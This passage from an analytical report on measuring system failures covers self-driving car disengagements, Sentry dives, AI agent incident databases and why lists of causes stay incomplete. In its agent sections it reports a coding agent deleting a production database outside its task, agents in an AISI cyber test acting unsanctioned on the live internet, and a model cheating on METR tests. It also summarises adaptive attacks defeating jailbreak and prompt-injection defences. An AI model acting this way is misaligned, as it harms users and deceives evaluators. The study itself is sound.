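Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how failures are classified. Waymo often used the phrase "disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". Banerjee and colleagues counted this as a machine-learning problem, because the software had to interpret the road user's behaviour. Khan and colleagues put poor behaviour by other road users in a category outside the driving system. The same reports could therefore produce very different shares for perception and for outside causes.

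The studies also cover different companies, and a few companies can dominate a result. Banerjee and colleagues describe 64% as the machine-learning share of all disengagements, but their table of causes omits Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which filed 70% of the reports. They also set aside Tesla because nearly all of its causes were unknown. The other four companies in the table filed 1,431 reports, and their combined machine-learning share is 64%. Volkswagen accounts for almost half of the hardware and software cases among those four. Without it, the machine-learning share would be 78%.

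Apple has an even larger effect on the most recent study. It filed 5,982 reports in 2022 and 3,194 in 2023, of which Khan and colleagues classified 25% and 60% as prediction. These roughly 3,400 reports make up 97% of the study's prediction cases. Prediction accounts for 24% of all reports in the study, but only about 2% of those from the other companies combined.

Apple's wording may also partly explain this result. As Apple's share for prediction rose from 25% to 60%, its share for planning fell from 32% to 8%. The software may have changed that much in a year, but Khan and colleagues noticed that companies had changed the prompts they gave their drivers. A driver who once chose a phrase about planning might now choose one about prediction for the same kind of event.

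The causes of disengagements also seem to vary with whether the driver or the car started them. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, control accounts for 30% of the disengagements that drivers started and 4% of those that the car started. Planning accounts for 18% of those that drivers started and 44% of those that the car started. One plausible reason is that a driver can feel the car brake too hard but cannot see the plan that made it brake. However, companies differ in how often their cars hand over control, so the pattern could also reflect differences between companies.

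Classifying reports automatically adds less error than these problems do, at least when the wording is familiar. Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro examples from 2022 and asked it to classify the 2023 reports. It agreed with the human readers on 95% of reports but on at most 78% of distinct descriptions, because a few common phrases make up most of the reports. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would do on reports from a new company with its own wording.

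Even a perfectly measured share would not show how often a cause occurs. In the early data, perception accounted for 53% of disengagements at Waymo and 50% at Delphi, a car-parts maker, but Delphi's rate of perception disengagements per mile was 62 times Waymo's. Waymo had about 248 in 1,060,200 miles, or 0.23 per 1,000 miles, while Delphi had about 287 in 19,751 miles, or 14.5 per 1,000.

### Counting against mileage

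Pan and colleagues' analysis of clustered disengagements, described earlier, covers 2017 to 2019. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in a month as that month's miles multiplied by a rate that rose or fell by a constant percentage each month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
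| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Pony AI had the fewest, and its rate was almost three times Waymo's. Because Waymo's monthly counts varied more than expected under a Poisson model, Pan and colleagues concluded that it was better to keep monitoring Waymo's cars than to claim progress.

This analysis accounts for exposure properly but does not include causes, so its model can show that something varied but cannot identify what. If the records had included reliable causes, the analysts could have checked whether Waymo's bad months came from a single source, such as a faulty software release, or from a general rise that might reflect harder routes.

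Waymo's rate of reported takeovers in these records is about a fifth of its rate in the data from 2014 to 2016. Its cars had probably improved, but a company that decides which takeovers to report can also lower its rate by changing its criteria. Differences between Waymo's and Zoox's rates could likewise come from different reporting criteria.

### What crash reports add

Crash counts depend less on judgement than disengagement counts do. California has required companies to report every collision involving a test car, normally within ten business days. Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 collisions in the 1.1 million miles they studied, or one per 26,600 miles. They compared the companies' crash rates with a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers and concluded that self-driving cars crashed 15 to 4,000 times as often.

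That comparison is biased against the self-driving cars. The human figure is close to the rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used, and people don't report every scraped bumper, whereas the testing companies had to. Comparing fatal crashes would be fairer, but they are so rare that a developer would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to do it.

Crash reports also leave the cause open to interpretation. In one collision in Mountain View, a Waymo car had signalled a right turn and stopped, then crept forward to see the crossing traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it. By law, the driver behind caused the crash, and the disengagement report listed the cause as a "recklessly behaving road user". Banerjee and colleagues attributed it to the car's perception system, which had not interpreted the scene in time, leading to a poor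 decision. All three accounts are defensible, but a database with one field for the cause would record only one of them.

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also collects crash reports on automated vehicles, under a standing order that it amended in 2025. These reports cover the whole country but omit the miles driven, so analysts have to get mileage from other sources. Waymo publishes its own crash rates per million miles alongside estimates for human drivers. Such comparisons can show whether the cars crash less often than people do, which disengagement reports cannot. But they group crashes by severity and type, such as a collision with a pedestrian, rather than by what went wrong in the software.

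An overall crash rate can also hide a problem on one kind of road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A car could have a good record across all its miles and still be dangerous on freeways if most of those miles were on city streets. Measuring that danger requires the number of freeway crashes per freeway mile, which can be calculated only if mileage is broken down by type of road.

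In the 1990s, researchers working for NHTSA classified the causes of human drivers' crashes by reading 1,183 crash reports and weighting them to resemble the national pattern. They attributed 44% of crashes to drivers failing to notice something, 23% to bad decisions, 8% to erratic actions and about 3% to defects in the vehicle. Khan and colleagues intend to produce a similar breakdown for automated vehicles, and they did their disengagement study to prepare for it.

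### Reports from an underwater robot

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. After each dive, its operators write a report in a standard format, with a paragraph on what they expected and what happened. They work for the institution that uses the data, so they have less reason than a car company to make the vehicle look good.

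In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 dives by the underwater vehicle Sentry, covering about 5,400 hours of operation. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives (43%), but the crew had to abort only 24 (5%). The failure rate therefore depends on whether any departure from the plan counts as a failure or only an aborted dive. Sentry had a dive with at least one departure about every 28 hours of operation and an aborted dive about every 225 hours (95% interval about 150 to 350).

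Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, read the reports and assigned each failure to hardware, software, the environment or human error. They agreed completely on 264 of 387 classifications, or 68%, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. This is a sensible way to save labour, but it leaves a mistake uncorrected when both models make it. The 68% is also not adjusted for agreement expected by chance.

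Thierauf and Scheutz report that hardware was the most common of four causes and that no cause accounted for a majority, but they do not give the share of each. Because the largest of four categories must contain at least a quarter of the cases, hardware caused between 48 and 96 of the 192 failures, or between 0.9 and 1.8 per 100 hours. For software, the environment and human error, we can infer only that each caused fewer than 1.8 failures per 100 hours.

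Many of these failures had more than one cause. On dive 510, a methane sensor hanging from the recovery hook caused drag on one side, and the robot could not hold its course above 0.6 metres per second. Someone classifying the failure could blame the hardware, the people who mounted the sensor there, or control software that could not compensate, but the models had to assign a single label. The crew solved the problem by limiting the speed of the following surveys, which would have been the right decision under any of the three labels.

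### A road test with access to the code

Investigators had much better evidence in a road test near Munich, reported in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026). The test used a Volkswagen van running Autoware, the open-source driving system whose bugs Garcia and colleagues had counted. The van covered 236 kilometres on 26 rides over four days in September 2025. It recorded the inputs and outputs of each part of the software, and an expert later reviewed every disengagement to find its main cause.

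There were 30 disengagements, or about one every eight kilometres:

- Perception caused 12. On eight occasions the software lost track of something it had already detected, including a bus directly ahead, and on four it misread or missed a traffic light.
- Planning caused eight. In six, the van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane, and in two it did not allow for traffic hidden behind other vehicles.
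- The safety driver caused six by taking over when the van was driving safely and legally.
- Hardware caused three, all through a broken connection between the software and the vehicle. Two of these happened during a turn and nearly sent the van off the road.
- Localisation caused one, when the van's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres on a highway.

The logs made it possible to identify needless takeovers, which most of the California studies count together with the rest. They made up a fifth of all takeovers in these logs, but that share could be quite different for a company whose drivers trust the car more.

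A low failure probability at each traffic light can add up over a route. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement, so the conditional failure probability was 1.3% per light. With 13 lights on the full route, the chance of at least one such disengagement on a ride was about 15%. Seegert and colleagues point out that developers would normally consider a 1.3% error rate good enough for a learned component.

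Even with access to the code, the investigators could not tell whether the position error came from a bad satellite measurement or from the software that processed it. The label "planning" is correct for the two failures with hidden traffic, but "a known gap that the team accepted" would be more informative. Autoware has a module for hidden pedestrians and another for intersections, but the team had switched both off because they did not work well enough for the situations on the route.

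One expert assigned all the causes, so it is unknown how well a second expert would have agreed. With only 20 failures, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time even if perception and planning were equally common causes. The test doesn't establish that perception is Autoware's main weakness on the road. The earlier study of Autoware's code found far more driving bugs in planning than in perception.

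### Rates by cause

The table gives a rate for each cause where the records have enough data to calculate one. For the 2022 reports, the counts come from Khan and colleagues and the mileage from Kohanpour and colleagues. Apple filed 73% of those reports, so the rates do not describe a typical company. The rows also use different definitions of failure, so they are unsuitable for ranking the systems.

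| Record | Numerator | Exposure | Who assigned the cause | Rate by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2014–2016 (Banerjee and colleagues) | 464 disengagements | 1,060,200 miles | Company's description, sorted by a keyword program | Per 1,000 miles: perception 0.23, hardware and software 0.16, planning and control 0.04 |
| Delphi, 2014–2016 (Banerjee and colleagues) | 572 disengagements | 19,751 miles | Same | Per 1,000 miles: perception 14.5, planning and control 10.9, hardware and software 3.5 |
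| California, 2014–2020 (Zhang and colleagues) | 9,511 disengagements | Not given | Company's description, sorted by students and a language model | None |
| California, 2022 (Khan and colleagues) | 8,151 disengagements with a known cause | About 5.1 million miles | Company's description, sorted by researchers | Per 1,000 miles: planning 0.46, perception 0.33, prediction 0.30, hardware and software 0.19, localisation 0.18, control 0.12, outside causes 0.03 |
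| Four companies, 2017–2019 (Pan and colleagues) | 479 disengagements | About 4.3 million miles | Nobody | None; 0.083 to 0.593 per 1,000 miles for all causes |
| California crashes, 2014–2016 (Banerjee and colleagues) | 42 crashes | 1,116,605 miles | Researchers, for two examples | None; 0.038 per 1,000 miles for all causes |
| Sentry (Thierauf and Scheutz) | 192 dives with a failure | About 5,400 hours | Two language models, with researchers settling disagreements | Per 100 hours: hardware 0.9 to 1.8, each other cause below 1.8 |
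| Autoware van (Seegert and colleagues) | 30 disengagements | 236 km (147 miles) | One expert with logs and code | Per 1,000 miles: perception 82, planning 55, needless takeovers 41, hardware 20, localisation 7 |

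## What incident reports and tests show about AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, sending emails or buying things. Much of the public record on agent failures consists of news stories, which can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without making the news. Analysts can calculate a rate for self-driving cars, even when they doubt the stated causes of failure, because the companies testing them report their mileage.

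The number of failures in a collection of such stories depends on three things:

reported failures = tasks attempted × failures per task × share of failures that get reported

Pan and colleagues accept incident narratives for listing causes but not for estimating rates, because the number of reports also depends on how much people use agents and how much attention journalists pay. If reports of agents deleting files rose from 10 to 40 in a year, agents might have become four times as likely to delete files, people might have given them four times as many tasks, or people might have given them twice as many tasks while journalists became twice as likely to report a deletion.

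### Public incident collections

Aviation has long required incident reports that include an analysis of what happened. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that AI has no such requirement, so analysts have to work from incidents that happen to be public. They devised a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) for one collection of these, the AI Incident Database. The scheme links a system's goal, the methods it uses and the likely technical causes of its failure, according to the database's *GMF* page. For example, if a smart speaker mistakes a private conversation for a command, an analyst might enter a voice assistant as the goal, speech recognition as the method and misheard speech as the likely cause.

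A news story seldom comes with logs, so the person classifying the failure has to infer the cause and can only call it "likely". Pittaras and McGregor (2023) described their work as preliminary.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified what went wrong between an agent and the people around it. They started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They found 950 candidates by searching product names, tags and titles, and kept 695 after checking the sources behind each one. They developed 12 failure modes from the incidents, revising the definitions more than sixteen times.

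They also coded autonomy as low (the user took part at every step) in 453 incidents and high (the agent took the lead) in 242.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did more than the user had asked | 261 | 91 |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had an effect | 152 | 38 |
| Users didn't know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
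| Users couldn't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Users came to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |
| A permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or put right the damage | 42 | 20 |
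| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

One incident can involve several modes, so the counts for the 695 incidents add up to 1,142. Two of the researchers coded 139 incidents separately and agreed well, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 depending on the mode. However, the researchers define an agent broadly. The incidents include a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and a speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m., and neither system is an agent in the sense used here.

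Wang and colleagues do not treat the counts as a measure of how common each mode is, writing that "we draw no inference from differences in their size". This is the right decision, because the counts depend partly on which failures get reported. One of the 261 incidents in the first row happened when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the user had not been a journalist, the purchase would probably not be in any database. Failures that a company catches internally are also rarely recorded in one.

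Coverage is incomplete even for public incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 relevant records, or a quarter of the total. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 were in one of the two collections and 16 in the other, but only six were in both. The overlap calculation used earlier for hazard lists gives an estimate of about 53 such incidents, of which 23 are in neither collection. The true total is probably higher, because both collections rely on media reports and so tend to find the same prominent cases.

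All 23 missed incidents fit one of the 12 modes, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their list is saturated. But by the rule of three, a mode missing from the list could still account for up to 13% of such incidents.

Some patterns in the table are plausible even without rates. The agent was working at high autonomy in 54 of the 60 cases where people had no time to stop a visible failure, as we would expect if it can act faster than its user can read. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are also from later years, so part of the difference may be due to changes in the products rather than to autonomy.

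### How MAST classifies failures in test runs

Developers can log every test run, including the successful ones, so tests avoid much of this selection. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such logs in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build a taxonomy of failures called MAST. It covers systems in which several agents share a job, such as one writing code and another checking it. The seven systems in the study failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

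The researchers built and applied the categories in three steps:

1. Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of causes and stopped when further logs gave them no new kinds of failure.
2. Three annotators separately labelled five logs at a time, discussed every disagreement and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds, their kappa was 0.88.
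3. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full set of 1,642 logs.

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They do not claim that the list is complete.

The kappa of 0.88 slightly overstates how well annotators agree, because it comes from a few logs and from people who had just spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. When annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop them, kappa was 0.79, which is still high. The o1 model reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels when its instructions included worked examples, but only 0.58 without them. Even with the examples, it missed 23% of the failure modes that people had marked, and people had not marked 17% of those it reported. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different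 language models could disagree on the detailed cause of a failure even when they had the same inputs and definitions.

In the system-design group, the most common failure modes were repeating a step (15.7%), failing to recognise that the task was finished (12.4%) and not following the task's requirements (11.8%). Losing earlier context (2.8%) and stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%) were much rarer. These figures reflect a particular mix of tests, in which 597 of the 1,642 logs came from one system for solving maths problems. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

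A common failure mode may also have little to do with whether a run fails. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs of other agents. With the Gemini 3 Flash model, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. They verified something incorrectly in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. An engineer who looked only at the failed runs would have ranked repetition first, although some repetition is probably a normal part of searching for an answer. The larger gap makes incorrect verification a more likely cause of failure, but does not prove that it caused the failures, because an agent that reaches a wrong answer for some other reason has more opportunity to approve a wrong answer.

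The list of failure modes depends on how many failures researchers read. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category but, on average, only 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%. MAST's 150 logs were therefore probably enough to identify its three groups, but some rare modes may be missing from its list.

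Which failures occur also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, and three MAST modes, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

### Four levels of diagnosis

Pan and colleagues propose a scheme for both single agents and groups, with four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. The second level covers whether the agent carried out its checks and followed its stopping rules, and the third covers whether it took only authorised actions.

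An incident from Wang and colleagues' collection shows how the levels work. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the software used for testing. It used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The coding in the table below is one reading of the public account, and the last column suggests controls.

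| Level | What failed at PocketOS | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The token allowed far more than its purpose required | A token limited to web domains |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent apparently did not check what its command would delete | An automatic check before every destructive command |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent took an irreversible action outside its task | Confirmation by a person, which the agent cannot bypass |
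| 4. Network and governance | One credential could reach both the data and the backups | Backups under separate control |

Wang and colleagues use the same event as an example of having no time to intervene. This category describes what the people at PocketOS could do about the failure, while the four levels show where engineers could have prevented it. Both descriptions are accurate, but counts from the two schemes cannot be compared.

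The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". A language model generated that sentence after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the log of commands for deciding whether to classify the failure as misconduct, at level 3.

Severe incidents will often involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues find failures at every level in recent cybersecurity tests where agents acted on real systems. The scheme is therefore better as a checklist for repairs than as a way to count incidents by category.

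### A test with a known number of runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no real-world harm from them.

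An incident database might record all of this as one incident. Because AISI reviewed every run, it is possible to say more. The share of affected runs is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. It is also possible to compare models:

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Actions | Share of runs affected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% (10% to 36%) |
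| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% (4.0% to 14.6%) |

The overall figure depends heavily on how many runs used Mythos 5. If AISI had used it for all 122 runs and the 21% rate had held, about 26 would have been affected instead of 10.

Counting actions instead of runs gives 19/122, or about 16 per 100 runs, nearly twice the other figure. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 19 actions are not independent events. The count of runs is better for estimating the chance that a run will go wrong. The count of actions is useful for judging how much an agent does once it has gone wrong, but it depends on where a coder decides one action ends and the next begins.

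The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. The interval of 4.0% to 14.6% is therefore too narrow. If this dependence halved the effective sample size, as clustering did for Waymo's disengagements, the interval would be about 3% to 18%.

All of these percentages apply to unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the scope of the task, although the behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The 8.2% is a conditional failure probability for this set-up, and it would be wrong to apply it to the agents the public uses. AISI does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is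 elsewhere.

Selection affects this sample too, though less than it affects a collection of news stories. These 122 runs were reviewed in full because one of them triggered a security alert. If AISI had run nine other tests of the same size with no such behaviour, the rate across all ten would be 0.8%. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should help show whether this test was exceptional.

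Companies that deploy agents could collect better data. Pan and colleagues recommend recording each failure with the exposure, in task-hours or tool calls, and the versions of the model, tools and permissions in use. They note that no public repository of field data does this yet.

### When cheating counts as success

Even with a complete log and a known number of attempts, a measurement can depend almost entirely on the definition of failure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found this when trying to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

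GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
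|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The results differ so much partly because the test contains few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A model that solved one of five long tasks honestly, cheated on three and failed the last would have a success rate of 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the three attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so scoring those three attempts differently can change it a lot.

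METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and which one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests by copying the answers may be useless. Measuring the model's capability is harder. Counting the tasks it cheated on as failures could understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve some of them honestly, but leaving them out removes most of the evidence about long tasks.

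The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as an ordinary success. METR thinks the wording of the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could get a different time horizon from the same model by rewording it.

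## Why no list of causes is complete for a learned system

The Pentagon's list of causes does not include the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol or the faulty specifications that contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. Analysts can add both, but only after somebody has seen the failures. For a system with learned components, there is good reason to think the list will never be complete.

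### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. *A testable category needs a condition that someone can describe beforehand.* Testers can't induce a condition, or write a decision rule for it, before they know what it is.
2. *A learned component has no full specification.* An engineer therefore can't list its possible failures by asking how it could fall short of one. A radar classifier has only its training pictures, and they leave open what it should do with a picture unlike any of them.
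3. *An open environment supplies inputs that nobody described.* New objects appear on roads and battlefields, and familiar ones appear in new combinations.
4. *A system can fail with every part working as built.* Checking the parts for defects therefore won't find all the causes that the analysts left out.

If these are true, a system can fail under a condition that nobody described, and the failure will fit only the residual category.

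The number of possible combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Suppose a car's developers describe traffic with 20 factors, such as weather, road surface and the type of vehicle ahead, and give each factor five values. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. If 1,000 cars each met a new combination every second, they would need about 3,000 years to meet them all, and the 20 factors include only what the developers thought of.

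Broad categories avoid the need for a separate category for every combination, but they are less useful for designing tests. "The software misidentifies an object", for example, covers an enormous number of combinations. Testers cannot induce misidentification in general, so they have to choose an object, a distance and a kind of light, and then they are testing a narrower category.

The premises show that nobody can prove a list complete, and they make it likely that most lists are incomplete, though a robot that moves identical boxes around a locked warehouse may be close to an exception. They don't show that lists are useless, because they don't establish how often the unlisted causes occur. A list could omit a thousand causes that together produce one failure in a million missions, or a single cause that produces half of all failures.

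### Hazards without a fault

The car industry has a standard based on the fourth premise. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken and the code contains no errors. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

ISO calls the weakness behind such a hazard a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the car should do, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Neither causes harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the perception system's poor accuracy, and the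 triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

A functional insufficiency resembles a coding error that has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and ISO accepts that one could interpret it as a systematic fault. ISO distinguishes the two because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and addresses only departures from it. A car that behaves exactly as intended would therefore pass, even in a situation where the intended behaviour is unsafe. ISO considers functional insufficiencies particularly relevant to machine learning.

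Developers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anybody knows about them, as the engineering software company Ansys explains. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a dark traffic signal on an empty street and treats it as a four-way stop | Low sun hides a red light, and the developers have seen this happen |
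| Unknown | The car passes a carnival float without trouble, although nobody tested one | Nobody can give a current example, because describing one moves it to the row above |

Developers have to shrink both hazardous groups. They can deal with the known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives. They first have to find the unknown ones, through long road tests, simulations and monitoring after release. ISO's 2021 draft called the known hazardous scenarios "Area 2" and the unknown ones "Area 3", and both the draft and the final standard have a separate chapter on evaluating the remaining risk from the unknown ones. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes the aim as showing that further unknown and unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

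The industry therefore does not expect a complete list. One of ISO's example tests is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. It covers unlisted causes as well as listed ones, because the driver doesn't have to know what might go wrong. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without such behaviour would put its rate from all causes below one in about 3,300 hours, provided that the run resembled ordinary use.

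ISO 21448 covers only some of the causes of failure. ISO left out cyber-attacks and deliberate abuse and refers readers to another standard for attacks on a vehicle's security, so a team that followed ISO 21448 perfectly could still have no plan for an attacker. ISO currently marks the 2022 edition as due for revision.

### How learned components fail on new inputs

Researchers have identified several reasons a component that does well in testing can fail in use. The best known is distribution shift, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training, either in kind or in how often each kind occurs.

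Suppose the drone's radar classifier is right on 99% of pictures without snow and 80% of pictures with snow. If 2% of the test pictures contain snow, it scores 98.6%. In a winter campaign where 60% of the pictures contain snow, it scores 87.6%, a ninefold rise in its error rate. Engineers can predict this drop with the same formula as for jamming, but only if somebody thought to separate the pictures with snow from those without.

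Some shifts in the data are too subtle for anyone to sort the pictures by them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. The researchers suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, but a tester could not look that up in a list of causes.

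A second reason is that a model may rely on an accidental cue. If every radar in the training pictures stands on a trailer, the classifier might learn to recognise trailers. It would still do well on a test set from the same source, because the radars there stand on trailers too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A network could identify the hospital system from the image alone with more than 99.9% accuracy. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, a model could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained.

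An analyst working from that software's stated purpose would have had little reason to list "the scan comes from a different hospital" as a cause of failure. Once someone has found the cue, it is easy to test for and add to the list, but the software may also rely on other cues that nobody has found.

Models with similar test accuracy can also behave differently on new inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of the training, and they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not.

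A developer who chose a copy by its ordinary test score could not have known which kind it was. The result also means that a list of a model's weaknesses may become outdated when a company retrains the model, even on the same data, because some weaknesses may disappear and new ones may appear.

All three experiments are several years old and used models much weaker than today's, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The mechanisms, however, don't depend on a particular model. All three experiments also used ordinary inputs that were not chosen to make the model fail.

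### Attacks that nobody trained for

An opponent can deliberately search for inputs that the list doesn't cover. Developers often defend a classifier with adversarial training, in which they attack it and train it to give the right answers. This usually helps against the attacks they used. For a list of causes, it matters whether the training also helps against other attacks.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, first appeared in 2019, when most research measured attacks that change each pixel of a picture by a small amount. The researchers added other attacks, such as simulated fog and snow, and tested classifiers on kinds of attack not used in their training. In the first version of the paper, training against one or even several kinds of attack did not make classifiers robust to unforeseen kinds. In a later version, some training methods did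 improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, but the researchers could not tell from standard measures of robustness which classifiers would withstand them.

Work on language models has produced a similar result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

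These attackers were skilled and had time to study each defence, so the 90% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users would succeed. It shows that a defence can block nearly every listed attack and still fail almost every time against an unlisted one. The highest failure rate found in worst-case testing is therefore only a lower bound on the true worst case.

When results from one system don't carry over to another, this can also help the defender. For example, altered road signs that had fooled research models often failed to fool commercial cars, but the cars' developers could not have relied on that without testing it.

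### Tempe, 2018

Experiments show that unlisted causes are possible. Accidents show whether they matter in practice, and whether somebody could have listed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that spot. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

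| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
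| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

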